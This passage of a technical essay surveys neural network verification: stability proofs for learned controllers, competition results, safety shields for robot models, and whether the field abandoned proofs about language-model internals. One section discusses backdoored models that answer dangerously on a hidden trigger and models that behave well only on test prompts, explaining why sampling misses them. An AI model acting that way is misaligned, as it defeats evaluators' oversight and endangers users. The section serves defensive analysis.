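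Splitting never settles a piece that contains the target, because D is zero at the target and any looseness pushes the bound above zero. One remedy is to allow a small tolerance, as Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) do in a code example in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, which accepts values of up to one millionth. In the example above, that tolerance would prove only that the state gets to within about 0.003 of the target.

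### Stability proofs for learned controllers

Earlier methods first proved that V decreases throughout the box and then looked for the largest region V(x) < ρ that fits inside it. Yang and colleagues show that this can leave out stable parts of the box. In the two-dimensional version of the example, the whole square is stable, but the earlier methods certify only the circle inside it, which covers 79% of the area. In six dimensions, the corresponding ball would fill only 8% of the box.

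The older condition can also be impossible to meet, because some states in the box may not lead back to the target. When Yang and colleagues used it for a simulated drone that moves in a vertical plane, they always found violations during training. With their new condition, α,β-CROWN completed the following proofs.

| System | Dimensions | Verification time |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 33 seconds |
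| Pendulum, controller sees only the angle | 4 | 94 seconds |
| Drone | 6 | 1.1 hours |
| Drone, controller sees only lidar distances | 8 | 8.9 hours |

When the controller doesn't see the full state, a second network estimates it. The proof then has to cover the estimation errors too, which adds dimensions. The number of cases can grow very quickly with dimension, since halving every side of a box produces 4 smaller boxes in two dimensions but 256 in eight. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that eight dimensions is still moderate, and they leave controllers that use camera images to future work.

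In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) reduced these times by changing how the networks are trained. Yang and colleagues had trained on individual states that violated the condition. The new method divides the box into smaller boxes, computes a bound on the violation in each, and trains the networks to lower these bounds. It splits the boxes where it can't yet prove the condition and passes the resulting division to the final verification. The time for the drone fell from 1.1 hours to 49 seconds, and for the lidar version from 8.9 to 0.8 hours.

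The proven regions also grew by factors of 16 and 164. If these factors refer to volume, the second region is only about 1.9 times as wide in each of its eight dimensions.

All these proofs concern equations that describe the plant, but a real drone also meets gusts of wind. Li and colleagues give a condition that allows for disturbances of limited size. This condition guarantees that the state stays in the region, but not that it settles at the target.

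They also cover barrier functions, which prove safety instead of stability. A barrier function h is at least zero in the safe states and must satisfy

rate of change of h ≥ −α·h

for some positive α. The closer h gets to zero, the more slowly it may fall, so a system that starts in a safe state never leaves the safe set.

VNN-COMP 2025 included two benchmarks from this area. LSNC-ReLU, named after Lyapunov-stable neural control, is the drone stability benchmark described earlier. Cersyve concerns learned safety certificates, which serve the same purpose as barrier functions. CORA and nnenum entered neither benchmark. The α,β-CROWN team says, in a report reproduced by Kaulen and colleagues, that its Clip-and-Verify technique can cut the running time for Lyapunov problems by more than half, partly by discarding parts of a box that cannot contain a counterexample.

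### Following the system step by step

Reachability analysis checks whether a system stays safe over a limited period, without needing a Lyapunov function. The verifier starts with a set of possible initial states and computes a set that is certain to contain every state the system could reach after one step. It then repeats the computation from that new set for each later step. If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for the period covered. Unlike a Lyapunov proof, this doesn't guarantee anything about later times.

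Errors build up because each step starts from the enlarged set computed in the previous one. In the earlier example, the true range of states shrinks by 10% per step. But suppose the verifier keeps only an interval for the controller's output and discards the output's dependence on x. If x and u can each be anywhere in [−1, 1], then x + 0.1u can be anywhere in [−1.1, 1.1], so the computed range grows by 10% per step. After 20 steps it is about 55 times too wide, and after 50 steps more than 20,000 times.

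Linear bounds avoid the problem in this example because they keep the relation u = −x, so the next state is exactly 0.9x. In a nonlinear system, some error remains at every step. CROWN-Reach, which extends α,β-CROWN to control loops, therefore combines linear bounds on the controller with polynomial approximations of the plant's motion. It can also split the initial set and follow each part separately.

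### ARCH-COMP 2026

Four tools took part in ARCH-COMP's category for neural controllers in 2026. The 12 benchmarks, some of which had several versions, included pendulums, aircraft and a docking spacecraft. The table gives the times Sasaki and colleagues list for successful proofs by three of the tools.

| Task | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeps a safe distance for 5 seconds | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
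| Robot avoids an obstacle, ordinary controller | 412 s | 135 s | No proof |
| Same, controller trained on sets of states | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Double pendulum stays within limits | No proof | 67 s | 825 s |
| Drone reaches and holds an altitude | 33 s | 3,466 s | No proof |
| Spacecraft keeps below a speed limit | No proof | Not listed | No proof |

The fourth tool, immrax, assumed that the controller reacts continuously instead of at fixed intervals, so its results are not directly comparable.

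The tools differ widely in what they can verify and how quickly. For the drone, CROWN-Reach divided the initial set into 1,024 parts and took almost an hour, while CORA finished in about half a minute. JuliaReach succeeded only when each range in the initial set was reduced to a hundredth of its original width. For the obstacle task, training the controller to be easier to verify made CORA about 180 times faster.

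No tool solved the spacecraft task in full. Simulated flights looked stable, but CORA's computed set of possible positions grew out of control within the 40 seconds the proof had to cover. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the safety rule, which is nonlinear in the spacecraft's position and velocity coordinates. Balancing a pole on a cart was also hard, possibly because the controller acts 50 times per second and each action adds error. CORA verified that controller only for a set of starting states 40% as wide as the original in each of four dimensions, or less than 3% of the volume.

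The benchmarks were the same as in 2025, and so were nearly all the verdicts. The main change was that JuliaReach became faster.

### An older line of research

Most of this work continues research that began before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and isn't a response to language models. Lyapunov published his theory of stability in 1892. Reluplex, introduced in 2017, verified a neural network for avoiding aircraft collisions. Yang and colleagues cite work from 2019 on learning controllers together with Lyapunov functions. The 2026 edition of the ARCH-COMP category was the eighth, which puts the first in 2019.

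The α,β-CROWN team's main results on Lyapunov stability came later. Zhouxing Shi, Huan Zhang and Cho-Jui Hsieh worked on both the 2020 paper that introduced transformer verification and the two 2024 papers about controllers. Li and colleagues motivate their work with self-driving cars, robots and power systems. Faster bound propagation, which had made harder control problems solvable, explains the work on controllers better than a retreat from language does. The timing fits this explanation, and the team continued to work on transformers and later proposed the vision transformer benchmark.

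### Robots driven by vision-language-action models

Network size is now a problem for verifying controllers too. Vision-language-action models, which build on large pretrained networks, turn camera images and an instruction such as "put the bowl in the drawer" into a robot's movements. Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, consider these models far beyond what existing verifiers can handle.

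Some researchers use the word "verification" for checks that are not proofs. *Do What You Say* (2025) simulates ten possible action sequences and has GPT-4o judge from images whether each one achieved its goal. *Pre-VLA* (2026) trains a separate model to reject bad actions before the robot carries them out. The model takes about 0.18 seconds per check and missed 2% of the invalid actions in its test.

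*Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* (2026) derives a mathematical limit on how capable and how robust to altered images any vision-language-action model can be at the same time. The limit is too weak to certify any particular model, and the paper describes it as loose for current ones.

Others apply verifiers to a small part of the system. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training*, study a camera-controlled robot arm that does not use a vision-language-action model. The image encoder stays fixed and passes only 32 numbers to a small network that chooses the actions. During training, they pass zonotopes through the small network and penalize wide output sets.

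The final guarantee is conformal, like NNV's probabilistic method. It covers random camera shifts of up to one degree and one millimetre in each direction. For one task, such a shift changes the robot's commands by at most 0.111 with 99% probability, compared with 0.191 after ordinary training (medians of three runs). A proof would also have to bound the encoder, to guarantee a limit on how far a camera shift can change the 32 numbers.

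Corsi and colleagues avoid that step by giving the small network its own sensors. In their system, FEARL, a large model converts the image and the instruction into a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. A safety network with two layers of 32 neurons combines this list with direct measurements, such as lidar distances, and chooses the action. In one version, the large model is SmolVLA, a vision-language-action model, and the safety network receives 16 numbers from it along with 11 lidar distances.

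The safety rules refer only to the measurements, such as a rule that the robot must not drive forward when an obstacle is close ahead. The verifier checks each rule for every possible list of context numbers, so the result holds even if the large model completely misreads the scene. Unlike in the safeNLP benchmark, the large model cannot produce an output outside the range that the verifier considers.

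For the SmolVLA version, the verifier certified 91.2% of the safety network's input space in 45 minutes. This is a statistical result, not a proof, with a target of 99.99% confidence that at most 0.5% of the certified region is unsafe. The 0.5% is measured by volume, but a robot may spend much more time in some states than in others. If it visited the unsafe states 100 times as often as expected from their volume, the paper's formula would allow violations in up to 46% of steps.

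Outside the certified region, a program called a shield checks each action and replaces unsafe ones. In simulation, the shield reduced SmolVLA's violation rate from 2.7% to zero but also lowered the model's success rate from 80.1% to 68.2%. Corsi and colleagues describe the performance losses across their experiments as small, which is hard to reconcile with this drop.

They also tested a version without an overhead view of the room on a real robot. It collided in 5 of 18 runs without the shield and never with it, and it reached its goal equally often in both cases. With so few runs, the shielded robot's true collision rate could still be as high as 15% at 95% confidence.

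The method works only for rules that can be stated in terms of the safety sensors' readings. Corsi and colleagues point out that it can't enforce a rule against placing a glass near the edge of a table, because the robot would first have to recognize the glass and the table in the camera image.

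## Whether the move away from model internals was realism or abandonment

Existing guarantees for full-size language models cover the model's responses, a filter around it or the code it writes. None comes from analyzing the model's billions of weights. This could be a realistic choice or an abandonment of the field's original aim, depending partly on how far researchers moved away from model internals.

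### What the competition verifies

Researchers propose the benchmarks for VNN-COMP, and the participating teams vote on which ones to include in the regular track. The selection is therefore a reasonable guide to what the field wants to verify. The table groups the benchmarks by application, covering the 25 that Kaulen and colleagues list for 2025 and the 30 from 2026.

| Application | 2025 | 2026 |
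|---|---|---|
| Images | 12 | 13 |
| Control and other physical systems | 6 | 9 |
| Synthetic tests of verifiers | 4 | 4 |
| Databases, video streaming and malware detection | 2 | 2 |
| Text | 1 | 1 |
| Unclear | 0 | 1 |

Some benchmarks' categories are debatable. For example, one image benchmark generates pictures of a vehicle ahead of a car and could also count as control. The unclear case is smart_turn_multimodal, which Ladner and colleagues do not describe. The only benchmark known to involve text is safeNLP.

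The text benchmark safeNLP supplied 1,080 of the 3,373 tasks in the 2026 regular track but only 100 of the 2,400 available points, because each benchmark is worth at most 100 points.

Classical verification did not lose participants to language models. Seven tools completed the 2025 competition, and their teams listed 23 members. In 2026, 13 tools took part, with 34 different people. Only α,β-CROWN and PyRAT list transformers among the networks they support, although several other tools also proved properties of vision transformers. No team says its tool can verify language models.

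The organizers' plans don't mention language models. Ladner and colleagues want stricter soundness checks, less tuning of tools to particular benchmarks, and a way to track progress from year to year. In the long run, they want verifiers to produce proofs that other programs can check.

The field's mailing list, vnn-list, which Clark Barrett opened in April 2019, had 27 threads by February 2026. The thread that comes closest to language models is a 2019 job advertisement for research on explaining language-processing systems. Most threads are calls for papers or competition notices, so the list reflects what the community organized together rather than everything its members studied.

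### The symposium

SAIV, the community's main meeting, has also grown. Giacobbe and Lukina's *Preface* (2026) to the 2025 proceedings reports 28 submissions and 13 accepted papers, eight of them regular research papers. In 2026, SAIV received 34 submissions and published 17 full papers.

Both editions covered formal methods for AI, which can include statistical certificates for chatbots, and AI for formal methods, which can include agents that write proofs. Both areas are also broad enough for the older work on image classifiers and controllers, so the papers could have shifted towards language models without any change in the official scope.

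The invited talks suggest wider interests than the competition's benchmarks do. Speakers in 2025 included Luca Arnaboldi, who helped create safeNLP, and Nora Ammann of the British research funding agency ARIA, who co-wrote a well-known proposal for AI with safety guarantees, discussed below. The same week, Corina Păsăreanu gave a keynote on the "semantic analysis of neural networks" at CAV, the larger verification conference that hosted SAIV, according to CAV's *Program*.

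### What the leading groups publish

At Illinois, Huan Zhang's team continued to develop α,β-CROWN and applied it to controllers and vision transformers, while Gagandeep Singh, who had co-written the 2019 DeepPoly paper, turned to statistical certificates and constrained code generation.

Clark Barrett's group at Stanford worked on verifying both model outputs and the models themselves. Barrett co-wrote Clover, the method for checking model-written code, and the 2026 transformer verifier by Huang and colleagues. Guy Katz's group at the Hebrew University also kept working on proofs about networks, including the circuit proofs described earlier. *Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation* (2025) estimates the robustness of language models, drawing on an earlier statistical method by Natan Levy and Katz.

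The two groups still cooperate on classical verification. The *Accepted Papers* list for FMCAD 2026, a conference on formal methods in hardware and software design, includes a paper by Barrett, Katz and three others on clause learning for neural networks. In clause learning, a solver records which combination of choices settled a case and skips every other case with the same combination. If a network has 20 unstable neurons and the signs of two are enough to settle a case, the solver can rule out 2¹⁸ (about 262,000) sign patterns at once.

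Taylor Johnson's group at Vanderbilt extended its verifier NNV to video, fairness and networks that process graphs, and wrote a successor in Python called n2v. Both tools also offer probabilistic guarantees. Martin Vechev's group at ETH Zurich is probably the clearest example of the move away from model internals. It built DeepT and later worked on type-constrained code generation. No ETH team entered VNN-COMP in 2025 or 2026.

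| Group | Proofs about networks | Language-model outputs or code |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois (Zhang) | α,β-CROWN, controllers, vision transformers | None in the competition description |
| Illinois (Singh) | DeepPoly, in 2019 | Statistical certificates, Lumos, SynCode |
| Stanford (Barrett) | Transformer bounds, clause learning | Clover |
| ETH Zurich (Vechev) | ERAN, DeepT, in 2021 or earlier | Type-constrained code generation |
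| Vanderbilt (Johnson) | NNV, n2v | None in the competition description |
| Hebrew University (Katz) | Clause learning, circuit proofs | Robustness estimates |

The table lists only some of each group's publications, but it shows individual researchers changing direction while the classical work continued.

### New work on transformers in 2026

Researchers also continued to study the internals of transformers. Besides the method of Huang and colleagues, they published BuFFeT and tighter softmax bounds in 2026. In September, the developers of NeuralSAT published ZonoGPT, which Ladner and colleagues cite. Its title describes a step "towards an abstract domain for verifying large GPT models". An abstract domain is a type of region, such as a box or a zonotope, that a verifier uses to enclose a network's values. GPT models are transformers that generate text.

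Other projects try to make a transformer's computation easier to check. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) looks for circuit explanations that a solver can check, and includes an experiment on a modified version of the 2019 language model GPT-2. Its published evidence includes verification records for individual inputs. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (2026) studies a kind of program that transformers can carry out. In October, Agarwal and colleagues proposed translating transformers into weighted automata.

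Work on internals has therefore not ended, and GPT-2 is a real language model, though small and old. But none of these projects has produced a proof about the open-ended behaviour of a current model.

### Who defends which view

No researcher in the field seems to have published an explicit accusation that it abandoned model internals, or a general defence of moving away from them. The arguments on each side come from people explaining their own choice of method. Singh's group explains why it doesn't use layer-by-layer bounds, and Agarwal and colleagues explain why outputs alone are not enough.

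In the best-known recent position paper, *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) write that the field has concentrated on efficient algorithms and treated support from programming languages as secondary. The 11 authors include Katz, Johnson and other developers of well-known verifiers. The neglected problem they describe is the lack of good languages for writing and checking specifications, rather than the move away from model internals.

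The competition's specification language originally could not express properties involving several networks or several runs of the same network. Version 2.0, released in December 2025, can handle several networks and nonlinear operations, and every benchmark in the 2026 regular track had a specification in the new format. Support for repeated runs would be a first step towards expressing properties of generated text, although those properties would also have to account for the random sampling of each token.

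### The argument from scale

The simplest argument for realism is that language models are too large to verify. Verifiers already struggle with very small transformers, and Casadio and colleagues doubt that verifiers will ever catch up with the size of language models. On this view, researchers who insisted on analysing the weights would have had nothing to offer people who use these models now.

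One reply is that verification has overcome size limits before. When researchers first verified the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, checking a property could take anywhere from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. According to Ladner and colleagues, the competition now allows 116 seconds per property. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of methods for verifying AI agents, compares agent verification today with neural network verification between 2017 and 2020. It estimates that the agent field is three to four years behind and calls neural network verification a mature subfield, citing ACAS Xu as an example of its industrial use.

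But this precedent mainly shows that verifiers became much faster on the same small networks. It doesn't show that they can handle models a million times larger.

A more promising reply is to change the network instead of the verifier. Training networks to be easier to verify greatly shortened some proofs about controllers, but Agarwal and colleagues cite attempts to limit transformers' sensitivity that had discouraging results.

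### The argument from missing specifications

Even a perfect verifier needs a property to prove, and nobody has a complete definition of a good answer. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* notes that a language model produces natural language instead of a fixed-length list of numbers, which makes it harder to close the gap between a formal property and its intended meaning.

Young goes further in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, arguing that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental, not just practical. Young argues, for example, that even simplified forms of semantic self-verification, in which a system checks the meaning of its own output, are NP-complete. This result alone doesn't rule out useful verification, since checking ReLU networks is also NP-complete and verifiers still solve thousands of such tasks each year. Young also makes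 arguments from information theory and physical engineering, which are about what a specification can capture rather than how long the check takes.

Researchers can answer that a partial specification is often enough. For example, a company can forbid a chatbot from revealing the email addresses on a list without defining good writing.

The lack of specifications also justifies only part of the move. It is a good reason to work on code and controllers, whose properties researchers can state precisely, but not to prefer sampling to proofs about internals. Statistical certificates need an oracle to judge each response, and if nobody can write one, drawing 300 responses is no more useful than analysing the weights. The case for sampling has to rest on scale and on how rarely outsiders have access to the weights.

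### The argument from useful guarantees

Proofs about code and controllers also protect people directly. A proof about Signal's encryption software benefits Signal's users even if no one understands the model that wrote the proof. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) describes the field's aim as guarantees about neural networks "and systems built from them", which covers work on whole systems.

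In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic accepts only part of this argument. Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to develop verified software but says this is no substitute for work on AI safety, and considers it uncompetitive to build only verified tools instead of generally capable AI.

Guarantees for a whole AI agent could cover more than the code it writes, but work on them is at an early stage. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* rates the evidence for its nine main claims on GRADE, a scale from medical research, and seven receive the lowest rating. Most studies come from a single group and cover a single type of task. No system in the survey is at once sound, complete, scalable, faithful to the intended meaning, and able to preserve the agent's usefulness. Two of the most important problems, writing the specifications and rechecking an agent's plan after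 it changes, are also the least studied.

### Guaranteed safe AI

A group of AI and verification researchers has proposed a much more demanding form of system-level guarantee. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and 14 others, defines a family of approaches with three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings
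- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification within the world model.

"Verifier" has a broader meaning here than in the rest of the field, because the property concerns the system's effects on the world instead of a network's output. If M is the world model, the guarantee might take the form

P_M(harm) ≤ ε

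for a small limit ε. Stability proofs for neural controllers are modest examples. The equations of the drone's motion are the world model, reaching the target is the specification, and α,β-CROWN supplies the proof.

Several of the authors, including Clark Barrett, Sanjit Seshia and Alessandro Abate, come from formal verification, and another, Ding Zhao, helped create a VNN-COMP benchmark. The authors compare advanced AI with critical infrastructure, which has to meet strict safety standards. Above some level of risk or capability, they want developers to have to show that their systems are safe. They also argue that suitable guarantees are feasible and that systems with them could compete with those without.

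Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) criticizes the reliance on a world model. Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, he argues, data about the starting conditions would rarely be accurate enough to prove strong guarantees for AI in the real world. Engineers have known about these limits for decades, and Dickson finds it puzzling that leading advocates of formal verification have mostly dismissed them.

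Any error in the world model weakens the guarantee, just as the gap between a weighted automaton and a transformer does. If a proof limits the probability of harm to one in a million within the model, but the model can be wrong by one percentage point, the real probability could be just over 1%. A better proof would not help, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the model.

A world model doesn't have to be accurate if it allows for a wide enough range of possibilities, as in the controller proofs that cover any disturbance up to a certain size. But a wider range makes the property harder to prove. For open-ended systems that talk to people, nobody knows how to choose a range that includes every relevant human reaction and is still narrow enough for a useful proof.

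In the comments below the essay, a collaborator of the physicist Max Tegmark defended the approach by arguing that engineers can design their systems so that verification is possible. Critics often cite the halting problem, the result that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will ever stop, but the collaborator replied that nobody needs to verify every program. The collaborator also expected AI to reach the level of a human PhD in theorem proving by 2026, which would "open the floodgates" for safety applications.

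The proofs about Signal and 123 other libraries suggest that this expectation about theorem proving was sound. They don't address Dickson's criticism, though, because processors follow rules that people designed and wrote down. Engineers can also redesign a program to make it easier to verify, which they can't do with a cell or a crowd. Another participant in the discussion, who strongly supports code that comes with its own proof, still found the proposals Dickson criticizes "wildly unrealistic".

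Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar objection about biology, saying in the talk that some proposals would need a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since scientists still do not know what much of human RNA does.

Tegmark, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describes a different way to use proofs in the talk *Provably Safe AI*. In one example, software analyzes a network that has learned to add numbers, then writes a Python program that does the same. A proof in Dafny shows that the program adds all numbers correctly, not just those in the training data. If the program replaces the network, the proof covers the system in use. If the network stays in use, researchers would also need to bound the difference between the network and the program. Tegmark calls addition a toy example, and no one has extracted a program that could replace a chatbot.

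Tegmark also argues that artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, as drugs without them are. But drug trials provide statistical evidence from a sample of patients, which is closer to a statistical certificate than to a proof. A law modeled on drug regulation would therefore allow sampling, unless it also required protection against people who search for prompts that produce the model's worst responses. Drug trials do not have to account for such a search, because patients do not look for the one combination of doses that will harm them.

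These advocates don't need proofs about every weight, so they could accept much of the move towards whole systems. But sampling a few hundred responses would provide far less than the high confidence they ask for.

### Prompts that no certificate covers

The main argument that the move was abandonment is that no certificate limits what a full-size language model itself does on every prompt. Agarwal and colleagues' argument about black-box verifiers implies that no method relying on outputs alone could produce such a certificate, even in principle. Researchers who stop analyzing internals therefore can't prove claims about the model that hold for every prompt.

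The first of two replies to the charge of abandonment is that classical certificates did not cover unseen prompts either. They covered only small changes to a known sentence. On this view, the field did not lose universal guarantees for language models, because it had never been close to having them.

The other reply is that software around a model can make some universal claims possible. VALID bounds the probability of any particular off-topic response, whatever the prompt. This is consistent with the argument about black boxes, because the software accepts or rejects responses by a known rule, which the verifier can reason about. Corsi and colleagues used the same idea to check a robot's safety rules for every output of a large model. But the approach requires a rule that software can enforce, and nobody has one for most of what people want from a chatbot, such as sound medical advice.

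### Rare and hidden behaviour

Sampling is also unreliable for finding deliberately hidden behaviour. Suppose an attacker tampers with a model's training so that it gives dangerous answers whenever a prompt contains a certain sequence of three tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 1.25 × 10¹⁴ possible three-token sequences. A random text of 100 tokens has 98 places where the trigger could start, so the probability that it contains the trigger is about 8 in 10 trillion. The probability that at least one of three million such texts would contain it is about 1 in 400,000.

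If a model misbehaves only when a text contains an attacker's trigger, a tester who samples random texts would almost certainly certify a failure rate below one in a million. The certificate would be correct for random texts but would not protect against the attacker, who knows the trigger. A model that recognizes test prompts and behaves well only on those would cause a similar problem, and a larger sample from the same distribution would not solve it.

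Defenders of the move can point out that the older methods would not have found the trigger either. Those methods usually keep a sentence's length fixed and let one or more of its words vary slightly, so they don't cover sentences with a trigger added. Compact proofs cover every input, but they only prove a lower bound on accuracy. A proven accuracy of 95.3% on 16.8 million inputs allows for up to almost 800,000 wrong answers, and a trigger could cause some of them.

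Voting over shortened copies of the input works better for classifiers, because inserting a three-word trigger cannot change the result if the certified radius is at least three words. This guarantee needs no access to the weights, so it is sometimes possible to protect against hidden triggers without analyzing a model's internals. But the guarantee applies to a fixed set of labels rather than open-ended answers.

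Hidden behaviour is still the strongest reason to keep working on model internals. Testing outputs reveals a trigger only if somebody happens to use it, but the mechanism that responds to it must be somewhere in the weights. Existing proof methods cannot search the weights of a large model for such a mechanism, but however much sampling improves, it could still miss the trigger.

### How many people work on internals

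A remaining complaint is that too few people work on proofs about internals for progress to be likely. The competition's 34 team members are few compared with the AI industry's workforce, and only some of them study transformers. Some researchers have also moved to other work, including the two developers of compact proofs who later worked on Anthropic's verified libraries.

However, the competition and the symposium both grew between 2025 and 2026. Their figures also leave out researchers who publish elsewhere, including most of those who work on interpretability.

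AI tools may make the number of people less important. Vibecheck, which its two developers built mostly with Claude Opus 4.8, settled only 56 fewer tasks than α,β-CROWN in the 2026 regular track. But it mainly combines known techniques, and its developers describe one component, a fast branch-and-bound solver, as "maybe new". Vibecheck is good evidence that AI can reduce the engineering work, but not that AI can find a way to keep bounds tight through 80 layers of attention.

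### Whether there was anything to abandon

The record suggests that the field hardly worked on the internals of large language models, although "realism" and "abandonment" both assume that it did. Shi and colleagues began with transformers of up to three layers in 2020 and considered BERT too hard. One of the workshops that preceded SAIV was about autonomous systems. The competition had no language benchmark until 2024, well after ChatGPT's release, and the justification given for safeNLP was a "notable lack of focus" on language.

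The tools also reflect this history. Luna, a bound propagator that LeCates and Wu published in 2026, supports fully connected and convolutional layers, ReLU and several simpler operations, but not softmax or the products that attention requires. That year, Liu and colleagues described transformer verification as still "at a very early stage".

The little work that existed continued after language models became popular. At least one new method for verifying attention, or a general method that includes it, appeared every year from 2020 to 2026. The absence of a gap, and the fact that 2026 was one of the busiest years, are evidence against a retreat.

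The evidence does not fit this reading perfectly, because Vechev's group and Singh had the expertise to continue and still turned to other methods. But DeepT and the other early methods handled sentence classifiers, so even these researchers did not abandon a method that worked for large text generators.

This history shows that the field did not abandon the problem, because it had never taken it up. The field may still have neglected it, given that language models are now the most widely used neural networks. It is hard to tell from past progress whether more effort would have helped. Certified radii have grown since 2020, but only on small models, which could mean that the problem is very hard or that few people worked on it.

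The technical evidence favours realism as the explanation for the largest models. Attention is hard to bound tightly and correct behaviour on text is hard to specify formally, and a larger field would have faced the same problems. The case for neglect is stronger for models of intermediate size. The sentence encoder behind safeNLP has about 22 million parameters, fewer than some image networks in VNN-COMP. A bound on how far a typing error can move the encoder's output would close the largest gap in safeNLP's guarantee, but no VNN-COMP benchmark yet requires one.
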